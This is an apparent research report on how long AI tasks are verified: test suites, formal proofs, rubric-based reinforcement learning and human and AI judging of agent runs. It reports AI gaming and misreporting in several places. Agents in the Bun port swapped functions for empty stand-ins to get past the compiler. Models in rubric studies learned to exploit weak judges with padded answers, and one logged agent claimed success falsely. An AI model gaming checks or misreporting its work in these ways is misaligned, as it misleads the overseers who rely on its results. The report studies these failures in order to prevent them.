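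Someone still has to choose the inputs and prepare each program for testing. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work to train agents. They collected 30,459 open-source projects and turned 1,648 of them into training tasks. For each one, an AI agent builds the original program. Other agents then write tests for different parts of it, using reports of which code the existing tests have not reached.

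Many generated tests are useless, so the system rejects a test if the original program fails it, if repeated runs give different results, if a dummy program can pass it, or if it checks too little of the output. The final suites average 404 tests and cover 73% of the original program's code. The whole process used about 137 billion tokens, or 83 million per program. Larger projects get more agents, so longer tasks do take more resources, but mostly computing rather than expert time.

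Yang and colleagues note that passing such a suite shows agreement only on the behaviour it tests. On average, the tests never run 27% of the code, partly because some of it is hard to reach through the program's ordinary commands. The tests can also run a line of code without using an input that would make it fail.

Few programs may be complete even when the average pass rate is high. After a Qwen model was trained on successful attempts at these tasks, its average pass rate on the tests for a separate set of 200 programs rose from 35% to 43%. But the number of programs on which it passed at least 95% of the tests fell from seven to three. Those numbers are too small to prove that training did harm, but the average did not rise because the model finished more programs.

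### A million assertions and nineteen regressions

MirrorCode and ProgramGym are made for evaluation and training, whereas the rewrite of Bun produced software that people went on to use. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its code included 535,496 lines in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate them into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking successful.

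The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once, and cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript and doesn't depend on the language of the program it tests, so he could run it unchanged on the new version. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions (individual checks of a result). He accepted the new code once the suite passed on all six platforms with no tests skipped or deleted.

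The port nevertheless broke some things that had worked in the old version. By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 such regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, code inside a Zig assertion always runs, but the Rust compiler leaves the kind of assertion that the agents used out of the released program, along with any code inside it. One such assertion contained code that helped the development server reload changed files, so reloading worked in the debugging version but broke in some released ones.

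Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent wrote 64 where the Zig code typically used at least 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects had more than that. A test could have caught the mistake, but only if someone had thought to create several hundred thousand files with long names.

AI reviewers also contributed to the result. At least two examined each change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. They found several errors that had passed the compiler, including one that freed the same memory twice. At one stage, agents assigned to make the code compile had replaced functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours. The Bun project therefore used both a programmatic specification and per-sample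 judgment, and Sumner did not try either one alone to measure its contribution.

Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, doubts that the tests could justify accepting so much code that people had not reviewed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley 2026), he points out that the same suite had failed to catch the many bugs in the Zig version. He is right that passing the suite does not show Bun to be free of bugs, but a port is meant to work at least as well as the old program, and it can do that with inherited bugs. The 19 regressions are better evidence against the suite, because they are differences between the two versions that it failed to detect.

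The new version has been in wide use since then. Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun in the installed files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed the change. His team has tested Bun's parsers with 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes, though he does not say how many of those faults came from the port.

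### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had a team of parallel agents write a C compiler in 186,000 lines of Rust. The agents developed it against GCC's "torture" suite, more than 900 C programs used to test professional compilers, and it passes all of them. Zhao and colleagues then ran the compiler on the tests from their own compiler task, which had played no part in its development. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Zhao and colleagues' own agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task with one of the search methods.

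Carlini's compiler failed roughly 50 of the hidden tests, almost all because it silently accepted invalid programs. A C compiler must reject a program that breaks the rules of the language, for example by passing three values to a function that takes two. The torture suite checks that valid programs produce the right output, but it doesn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. The compiler passed more than 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs.

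GCC correctly rejects the invalid programs, so the project had a source of right answers throughout. To find the fault, someone had to think of running both compilers on programs that shouldn't compile. Even with a reference implementation, testers have to choose which inputs to try, and a suite of 900 programs that experts trust can omit a whole category of them.

Matching the output is also only part of what people want from a compiler. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski says his impression is that Carlini stopped when progress slowed and the agents began introducing bugs while trying to make the compiled programs faster, but Adamczewski says he does not know Carlini's criteria. Speed would be easy to measure against GCC, but someone would still have to decide how much slower than GCC is acceptable.

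### Proofs that a computer can check

A test suite covers a finite number of inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In a formal language such as Lean, a person or an AI writes out a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a computer to check that each step follows from earlier ones. A valid proof that a program meets its specification rules out every violation, including on inputs no tester would have imagined. A longer proof takes more computing to check, but the check doesn't depend on a person staying attentive through thousands of steps.

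The checker cannot establish that the theorem expresses what someone wanted. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Even then, it doesn't limit how long the program may take. The writer of a formal specification can forget a requirement, just as the users of the torture suite overlooked invalid programs, and a correct proof will not reveal the omission.

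For some tasks, the length of the work has little to do with the length of the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and its first proof ran to more than a hundred pages. A large piece of software usually needs a much longer statement, because someone has to define the behaviour of its many separate features. Other mathematical work starts without a suitable statement. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, collects unsolved mathematics problems for which the contributor can write a program that verifies a solution. He says the main bottleneck is coming up with problems that are interesting and unsolved and also have solutions a program can check.

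### What length does by itself

The port of Bun gives a rough estimate of how the chance of having no missed faults falls as a program grows, if testing stays equally good per line. The port had 19 regressions in 535,496 lines, or about one for every 28,000 lines. If missed faults were spread evenly and independently at that rate, a program the size of gotree (16,000 lines) would have a 57% chance of containing none, and a program the size of Bun would have almost no chance. For Bun to reach 57%, its tests would have to miss only about 1/33 as many faults per line.

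Small error rates therefore compound in tests, as they do for the reader who assesses each step of a trajectory correctly 99% of the time. Users of Bun may tolerate a few faults that the developers soon repair, but in training, one gap in the tests can do much more damage if an agent finds it and exploits it on every attempt.

Longer programs also take more work to test, but an existing program can supply the expected outputs, which are the hardest part to automate. Agents can generate thousands of inputs to run through it. The port of Bun needed little new work on tests because Bun's developers had already spent years writing them, so the true *S* was much higher than the amount Sumner had to spend. The same is true of GCC and its torture suite. Several of SpecBench's large tasks could have had much bigger visible suites if existing programs had been used to generate the expected outputs.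 GCC, for example, could have done this for the C compiler task. The wide gaps on these tasks are evidence of too few tests, and only weak evidence that a good suite is out of reach for programs of that length.

For a new product with no predecessor, a computer can still generate the test inputs, but someone has to decide what the program should do with each one, and a user might be happy with any of several outputs.

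## Rubrics for tasks with many acceptable answers

When several outputs are acceptable, a developer can score them with a rubric instead of a test. Researchers have trained models this way on medical and scientific questions that have no answer key.

### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a model has to write the advice mentioned earlier, for someone who is considering a job offer. A rubric writer might choose four criteria and give them these weights:

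| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Compares the pay in the two jobs, including benefits | +5 |
| Points out that the offer may be negotiable | +3 |
| Mentions the notice period in the current job | +2 |
| Invents facts about the new employer | −4 |

An AI judge reads an answer and decides whether each statement is true of it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then compute the reward as

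*R* = [Σ₊ *w*·*g* + Σ₋ |*w*|·(1 − *g*)] / Σ |*w*|

*w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds the statement true and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the positive criteria and Σ₋ over the negative ones. An answer also earns credit for each fault it avoids. The total weight in the example is 14. An answer that compares the pay, mentions the notice period and invents nothing earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11, for a reward of 11/14, or 0.79. An answer that leaves out the pay but does everything else right earns 9, for a reward of 0.64. Training reinforces the answers that score above the average for the same prompt.

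The rubric's writer settles in advance which qualities matter and how much weight each gets. The judge only decides whether an answer has them, for instance whether a vague remark about "the whole package" counts as comparing the pay. The more finely the writer divides the task, the less is left to the judge. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) points out that a more reliable judge can work from a coarser rubric, which may take less effort to write.

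### What experts spend on writing rubrics

PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, which takes human experts at least several days. Two engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's original authors. They kept splitting requirements until they thought an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final requirements, an average of 416 per paper.

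Two other benchmarks use much shorter rubrics. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria written by experts for research reports on topics from business planning to history. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) scores agents that turn design files into working web pages over dozens of steps.

| Benchmark | Criteria per task | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 20 to 43 | Over 2,800 hours for 101 tasks, or about 28 hours each |
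| PaperBench | 69 to 1,963 | "Many tens of hours" per rubric |
| LH-Bench (web pages) | The same 4 for the agent's process and 8 for the result, on all 33 tasks | Four engineers wrote the process criteria |

Writing rubrics for short tasks can also take a lot of work if there are enough of them. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, drew on 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

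Replicating a paper is a longer task than writing a report. PaperBench's rubrics have about sixteen times as many criteria as ResearchRubrics', but they seem to take much less than sixteen times as long to write. ResearchRubrics took just over an hour of work per criterion, though its total may include work other than writing. If a PaperBench rubric took 50 hours, each criterion took about seven minutes. Many of PaperBench's criteria are probably repetitive, since 1,815 of the 1,963 in its longest rubric check that some part of the experiments ran. This compares teams with different habits, and neither benchmark relates writing time to the length of individual tasks.

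In LH-Bench, the number of criteria stays the same whether a design has one screen or more than 70, because the engineers wrote criteria for the workflow, such as whether the agent inspected the design before coding. The amount of judging still grows with the number of screens, since an AI model compares the finished pages with the design screen by screen.

Judging with a rubric also costs money. Starace and colleagues estimate that a person needs 12 hours to grade one replication attempt, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour. Their AI judge cost about $66 per attempt at 2025 prices and agreed with human graders on 83% of criteria. Judging the 320 attempts that Mechanize assumed would cost $384,000 with people and about $21,000 with the AI judge, while 50 hours of writing costs $5,000. The break-even formula could ignore the cost of running ordinary tests, but for a task this long, judging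 costs more than writing.

### Errors by the judge

Those figures are for answers that were not tailored to the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns to tailor its answers. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge for the reward. A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

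With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as passing an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

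A real judge has many weaknesses, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge and reproduced reward hacking under controlled conditions.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

A better judge cannot enforce a criterion that is missing from the rubric. After training with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained and untrained models on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The panel found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise.

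Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the answer to avoid something, or the judge to check whether a claim is true, carried only 8.6%. During training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

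With those weights, the second kind has little effect on the model's reward. If the model stopped satisfying those criteria altogether, it would lose about 4.4 points of reward (8.6% of 51.6), which it could recover by raising the first kind by five points. HealthBench's physicians gave 22.5% of the weight to the second kind, so expert rubrics can be less lopsided, but they still favor the first kind. It is much easier to list the facts that an answer should contain than all the ways in which it could mislead. The evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with different weights.

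*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the criteria the same but changed how the verdicts on them were combined. The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the one important decision make up the points with minor advice. In a test on edited medical answers before any training, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

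Training with the ordinary sum raised a small model's score on HealthBench's criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the answer should not bury the referral in a long text.

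The damage was not the same in every field. Two AI judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric, and preferred the untrained model this often:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Training on rubrics clearly improved the writing, according to both judges, and clearly harmed the medical answers. The judges disagree completely about science, so the result there depends on which judge a reader trusts.

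### Rubrics written by AI models

Since experts are expensive, developers often have an AI model write the criteria. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied documents cannot support. One task requires a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. An AI model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, as if the lack of trials proved that the drug doesn't work. Under that rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no figure could be derived scored 36.

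For each task, a second model read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if this answer made claims that the documents did not support but still scored at least as high as the honest answer. On the 150 tasks given to all eleven rubric-writing models, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% to 26% across models.

These rates apply to tasks built as traps, and they depend on the model that checks the answers for unsupported claims. When Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores from 45 hard tasks and changed only the checker, the rate rose from 33.3% to 75.6%. Rubrics based directly on the benchmark's own lists of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited on those 45 tasks. This shows that a sound rubric is possible for such tasks, but the comparison favors these rubrics because the checker uses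 the same lists.

### Four repairs

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Without lowering the ordinary score, this raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, which was still much lower than the untrained model's 54.1.

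Scoring criteria in all-or-nothing groups could work badly on long tasks. Dividing PaperBench's average of 416 criteria into five equal groups would put about 83 in each. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would complete a given group in 1.4% of attempts. PaperBench uses a weighted average so that agents get credit for partial progress.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable, but no single shortcut reliably raises the score. They tracked quality with a stronger judge that was not used in training. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training was 57.4 with half the criteria dropped and 50.4 without dropout. On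 medical questions, the gain was 2 points.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science model trained without dropout had reached 67.5 early on, so stopping it then would have given a better result than continuing with dropout. To do that, a developer has to notice the peak, and checking for it with the stronger judge costs 20 times as much as using the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. When those probabilities stop converging, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric requires.

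Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Another way is to look for flaws in the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one AI model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. In the simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the capital. The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Models trained on them did best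 in 13 of 15 comparisons. The process can only repair defects that the second model recognises, so it offers less protection on questions where AI judges share a misconception.

Rubrics can also lack subject knowledge, because a model that writes criteria from memory tends to list general qualities such as clarity. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have an agent research each question for relevant facts and common mistakes, then turn its findings into criteria. A model trained on 1,000 questions with these rubrics scored 73.7 on the ResearchQA benchmark, 3.8 points above the best comparison model, although several of the comparison models had trained on 16,000 to 90,000 examples. The models also differed in their earlier training, so the rubrics may not account for the whole gain.

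### Whether longer rubrics help

Random judging errors do less harm in a long rubric than in the step-by-step reading described earlier, because the score averages many verdicts and they don't all have to be right. Suppose a judge is wrong on 17% of equally weighted criteria, as PaperBench's judge was overall, and its errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. The typical error in the final score is then about 8 percentage points with 26 criteria and 2 points with 416. This is an advantage of long rubrics for comparing finished agents.

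The advantage shrinks in training because the model learns to exploit the judge's errors, which then mostly go in one direction and no longer cancel. Adding criteria also doesn't fix the main omission if nine-tenths of them still reward adding material. Sharma and colleagues found that longer research reports tended to score higher even when the systems hadn't been trained on the rubrics (the correlation was about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems), though they attribute much of this to the longer reports containing more useful information.

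Longer wording can make a rubric worse. When Sharma and colleagues had an AI model expand the experts' criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement between one AI judge and human graders fell from 0.76 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Short examples written by people raised agreement slightly. The Qwen Team also found that over-detailed instructions made its AI evaluators perform worse. The additions in *Rubric Armor* probably work because each one addresses a specific bad answer that the old rubric let through.

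### Rubrics for whole agent runs

Nearly all the evidence about training comes from single answers, most of them to medical or scientific questions. Mei and colleagues trained an agent that searches over several turns, but their rubrics score its final answer. PaperBench used its rubrics only to evaluate agents, which could not see them, and Starace and colleagues could not rule out loopholes in those rubrics. A rubric with 400 criteria might be harder to exploit during training than one with 26, or it might offer more easy points, and these studies can't show which.

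Some researchers reduce the work of writing criteria by reusing them. In *TRCA* (2026), an AI model writes one set of criteria for each type of task before training. The criteria reward steps that find relevant evidence or advance the task, and penalise actions that the software cannot carry out. Longer runs therefore don't require more writing, but every step still has to be scored.

Unfinished runs are harder to score. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train agents to act safely, gives a fixed reward of −0.5 to any run that reaches its token limit, on the grounds that such a run is too incomplete to score reliably. Runs on long tasks are more likely to reach the limit, and a nearly finished run gets the same penalty as a hopeless one.

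If part of the result is checkable, a test can control when the rubric counts. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions from long collections of documents, and gave the rubric reward only when the final answer was correct. Giving it for every answer lowered the average score from 59.0 to 57.1, because the model could earn points by listing plausible names from the documents without solving the question.

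LH-Bench provides the most direct evidence on judging long runs with a rubric. Gupta and Chandwani had three AI judges score the same 92 runs with two sets of criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 with eight criteria written by an AI model and 0.60 with four written by the engineers. Either the number of criteria or who wrote them could explain the improvement, since the two sets differed in both.

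The AI judges agreed much less with a person. An expert compared the finished pages side by side, and the kappa between the expert's verdicts and the AI scores for individual runs was only 0.08 for the pages and 0.06 for the process. The expert and the AI judges both put the same agent last on average, so the AI scores were more useful for ranking agents than for deciding whether a particular run was good. Training requires judging individual runs. But only one expert gave these verdicts, and another might also have disagreed with them.

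## How well people judge long trajectories

The chance that a second expert would have agreed about LH-Bench's web pages depends partly on whether the experts have to accept or reject the finished result, find the step that caused a failure, or say whether every step was sound.

Rejecting a bad result, finding its cause and judging every step are very different jobs, as a travel-planning run of 223 steps shows. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that had to plan a three-day trip to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. One agent recorded $317 as an apartment's price for two nights, when it was the price for one. Flights cost $596 and two nights really cost $634, so the plan came to $1,230 before food. A reader can reject the plan using only the itinerary, the prices and the rule that prices are nightly. Finding the cause means going back to step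 73, where the agent first misread a price. Someone judging every step also has to notice that a manager agent later corrected a sum from $357 to $257, which was right but didn't fix the lodging price.

Even here, people could reasonably disagree about what caused the failure. At step 73, the agent misread the price of an apartment the team did not choose, and at step 74 it misread the price of the chosen apartment. The reference answer is 73 because that record came first in the same output. TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, had also failed the plan for other reasons without running its budget test, so correcting the price might not have been enough for the plan to pass.

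### Agreement, chance and accuracy

Researchers usually check human verdicts by having two people judge the same runs and counting how often they agree. Raw agreement can look impressive when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two people giving mostly that verdict will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the measure used for LH-Bench, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

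Here *p*_o is the share of cases on which the two judges agree, and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave random verdicts at their usual rates.

In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) compared a human reviewer with an AI judge on 224 runs by agents that monitor industrial equipment. Each decided whether a run contained a hallucination, a term that the study stretches to cover skipped steps and false claims of success as well as invented facts. Their verdicts work out as follows:

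| | Human found a hallucination | Human found none |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge found a hallucination | 141 | 36 |
| AI judge found none | 12 | 35 |

The human and the AI judge agreed on 176 runs, or 79%. But the human flagged 68% of the runs and the AI judge flagged 79%, so random verdicts at those rates would agree 61% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.46.

Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction to three or more judges. When judges have to pick one step out of a hundred, they rarely agree by chance, so kappa is almost the same as raw agreement.

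Neither kappa measures accuracy, since judges who share a misconception can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because if only one step is the right answer, at least one of two people who name different steps must be wrong.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from five benchmarks that include software repair, travel planning and website tasks. Twenty-two computer science graduate students, who knew the runs had failed, read the logs. For each run, a student named the role responsible, such as the agent that finds accommodation, and the earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody later repaired.

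More than one student labelled 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of answers to compare. The students blamed the same role in 66.1% of pairs. They agreed much less about the step:

| Distance between the two students' answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

Most of these disagreements were large. When two students blamed different roles, the steps they chose were a median of 42 apart, so they probably had different explanations of the failure. If each run has one correct step, the average student was right at most 70% of the time, and possibly much less, because both students can be right only in the 40.3% of pairs that agree, and at most one can be right in the rest.

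Some of the 66.1% agreement on roles would be expected by chance, because most runs have only a few roles to choose from and some roles get most of the blame. In the final labels for software repair, for example, the diagnosing agent is responsible for 79 of 128 failures. If students had assigned blame at random in the proportions of the final labels for each benchmark, they would have agreed on about 30% of runs. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is therefore about 0.5, assuming that the 294 runs have the same mix of tasks as the full set.

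A log can also make it hard to tell who did what. In one software run, the decisive entry appears under the computer terminal's name, but the terminal was only relaying another agent's report that it had finished. The reference answer attributes the failure to that agent, which had reported success although a required configuration file was missing.

Practice may improve agreement. The students chose the same step in only 24.7% of pairs in an earlier round on 100 runs, where they learned how to search the logs, and in 40.3% in the main round. The definition of a cause was the same in both rounds, but the later runs may also have been easier. Two experts settled the remaining disagreements, and the team discarded 60 of the 1,200 runs it reviewed, some because the cause was still ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues caution that agreement between the students does not show how accurate the final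 labels are.

### Higher agreement, with help from AI models

Annotators agreed far more often in a similar study, *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Three people read each failed run and chose the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, and 0.67 on 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps.

This is the closest these studies come to comparing how well people judge short and long runs, and the drop is in the direction we would expect if longer runs are harder to judge. But customer service and programming differ in many ways besides length. A reader can check most customer-service decisions against a page of rules, whereas judging a code change can require knowledge of the whole project.

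The lower figure also leaves out the hardest runs. Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs and dropped 24 on which no two annotators chose the same step. On the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Including the dropped runs lowers this to 52%. It follows that all three annotators agreed on only about 43 of the 110 runs.

The annotators also had a lot of help, because they saw the details of the failed tests and the answers that three AI models had proposed. The final labels matched the individual models' proposals on 53% to 77% of the customer-service runs and 31% to 56% of the coding runs, so the annotators did not simply copy one model. But three suggestions can narrow a choice among 120 steps to two or three, which makes people agree more even when all the suggestions are wrong. The students who worked on LongRCA Bench had AI-written summaries of each run,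 but those summaries did not propose a cause.

An AI model was even more involved in *Failure as a Process*, where Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,794 runs by coding agents working at a command line. The team considered the runs' more than 63,000 steps too expensive to annotate entirely by hand, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited evidence. Two people then read the complete run, checked the evidence and decided on the final labels. On the failed runs, their kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label.

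Both people started from the same draft, so they agreed on every label that neither of them changed. If each independently accepted 90% of the draft labels without thinking, they would agree on at least 81% of labels, however good or bad the draft was. Psychologists call the pull towards a suggested answer anchoring, and it could account for some of the high agreement.

Deference to the draft may not explain all of the agreement among annotators. A good draft also makes people agree by pointing them to the right evidence, which makes their labels more accurate. The failed runs were also fairly short, averaging 42 steps, and half had gone decisively wrong by step 7, so annotators had fewer plausible places to look. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a second group of annotators to label the same runs without a draft.

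The order in which reviewers see information probably affects their judgments. Badave and colleagues gave their reviewers a file that included the AI judge's verdict and told them to ignore it until they had reached their own. The resulting kappa of 0.46 suggests that the verdict did not sway them much, although we can't tell how many looked at it early.

### Judging every step

People disagree about individual steps even in fairly short runs. For a preliminary study, Qi and colleagues had three computer-science undergraduates look for mistakes in 50 failed runs averaging 27 steps. The students could mark a step as wrong only if they could cite evidence, such as an instruction the agent had violated. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.538.

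If each student marks 40% of steps as wrong, that kappa means two students agree on about 78% of steps. If they are also equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is roughly 0.78. Shared misconceptions would make the true accuracy lower.

The earlier illustration assumed a reader who judges 99% of steps correctly and so has a 90% chance of getting through ten steps without a mistake. At 87% accuracy, that chance falls to about 26%, so checking every step would already be an unreliable way to judge a ten-step run.

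Readers also have to decide which mistakes matter. The three students unanimously identified 381 mistakes, or 7.6 per run, and longer runs contained more of them. After setting aside the one mistake in each run that caused its failure, they sorted the other 331:

| What happened to the mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent repaired it | 61.9% |
| It still affected the run at the end | 31.4% |
| It remained but nothing depended on it | 6.6% |

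Agreement on this sorting was lower still, with a kappa of 0.378. To decide that a mistake was harmless, a reviewer has to check that no later step relied on it, which takes more work the longer the rest of the log is. A reviewer who skipped this check and penalised every mistake equally would judge the agent unfairly, because it had already fixed most of them.

In one of the customer-service runs, an airline's agent had to change a booking and, if the customer's $200 budget allowed, upgrade it. At step 13, it left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline's rules require the same class for every flight in a booking. Several payments then failed, and the agent handed the customer over to a person. The agent could still have completed the request after missing the fee, but the offer committed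 it to something impossible. The human annotators chose the offer as the cause of the failure.

### Testing the labels by restarting the agent

Since agreement cannot show whether a label is right, researchers need some other way to check it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart the agent at different points in a failed run and see how often it now succeeds. They reconstruct the files and other conditions as they were after step *t*, then let the agent continue from there many times. The task's own tests decide whether each continuation succeeds. The share of successes estimates

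*V*(*h*_t) = the probability that the agent succeeds, given its history *h*_t and its remaining budget of steps

The loss at step *t* is then Δ_t = *V*(*h*_t−1) − *V*(*h*_t). If the agent succeeds in 60% of continuations after step 11 but 10% after step 12, step 12 lowered its chance of success by 50 percentage points. Over a whole failed run, the losses minus any partial recoveries equal the agent's initial chance of success.

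A person with a software engineering background read 30 failed coding runs and marked the first mistake in 23 of them. Two of these labels fell where the agent's chance of success dropped most sharply. Three fell earlier and 18 fell later, including 10 at points where the run was already almost certainly lost. Shen and colleagues tested 10 of the labels directly by restarting the agent just before and just after the marked step. For five of them, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before it.

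Four AI models that labelled the failed runs did no better. Of their 162 labels, 67 came before the sharpest drop, 7 fell on it and 88 came after it. Shen and colleagues conclude that these labels do not mark the causes of failure and do not consistently mark its symptoms. Some labels may come late because a reader notices an error message long after the agent adopted the wrong idea.

However, the restarts don't measure mistakes exactly, because *V* depends on what this particular agent tends to do. If the agent misreads a certain file almost every time, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, so the misreading barely lowers that chance, though a reader would still be right to call it a mistake. Small drops in *V* are also easy to miss with only 16 continuations on each side of a step. And these results come from one person's labels, so another reader might do better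 or worse.

Some failures may have no single cause. Shen and colleagues distinguish runs in which one drop in the agent's chances of success accounts for at least half of the total loss from runs in which those chances erode over several steps. About two-thirds of the AI models' labels were for runs of the second kind. If the failures in LongRCA Bench are similar, some of the students' disagreement comes from looking for a single cause where there is none, and more careful reading would not remove it.

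Restarting can replace human judgment only under favourable conditions. Each failed run took an average of 331 continuations, and the team could exactly reproduce only 70 of the 94 runs it tried. The method also needs a reliable test of the final result, so developers can't use it for the fuzzy tasks where they most need human judges.

### Accepting or rejecting a run

In most of these studies, the annotators already knew from a checker or an answer key that the run had failed. They only had to explain the failure, so their labels are weak evidence of whether they would have noticed it.

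The person who read runs for Shen and colleagues did not have this information. The reader was given 30 failed runs mixed with 10 successful ones, and had to mark the first mistake in each run or answer that there was none. The reader found no mistake in 7 of the failed runs and found a mistake in 1 of the successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, the main AI judge in the study, found mistakes in 8 of the successful runs.

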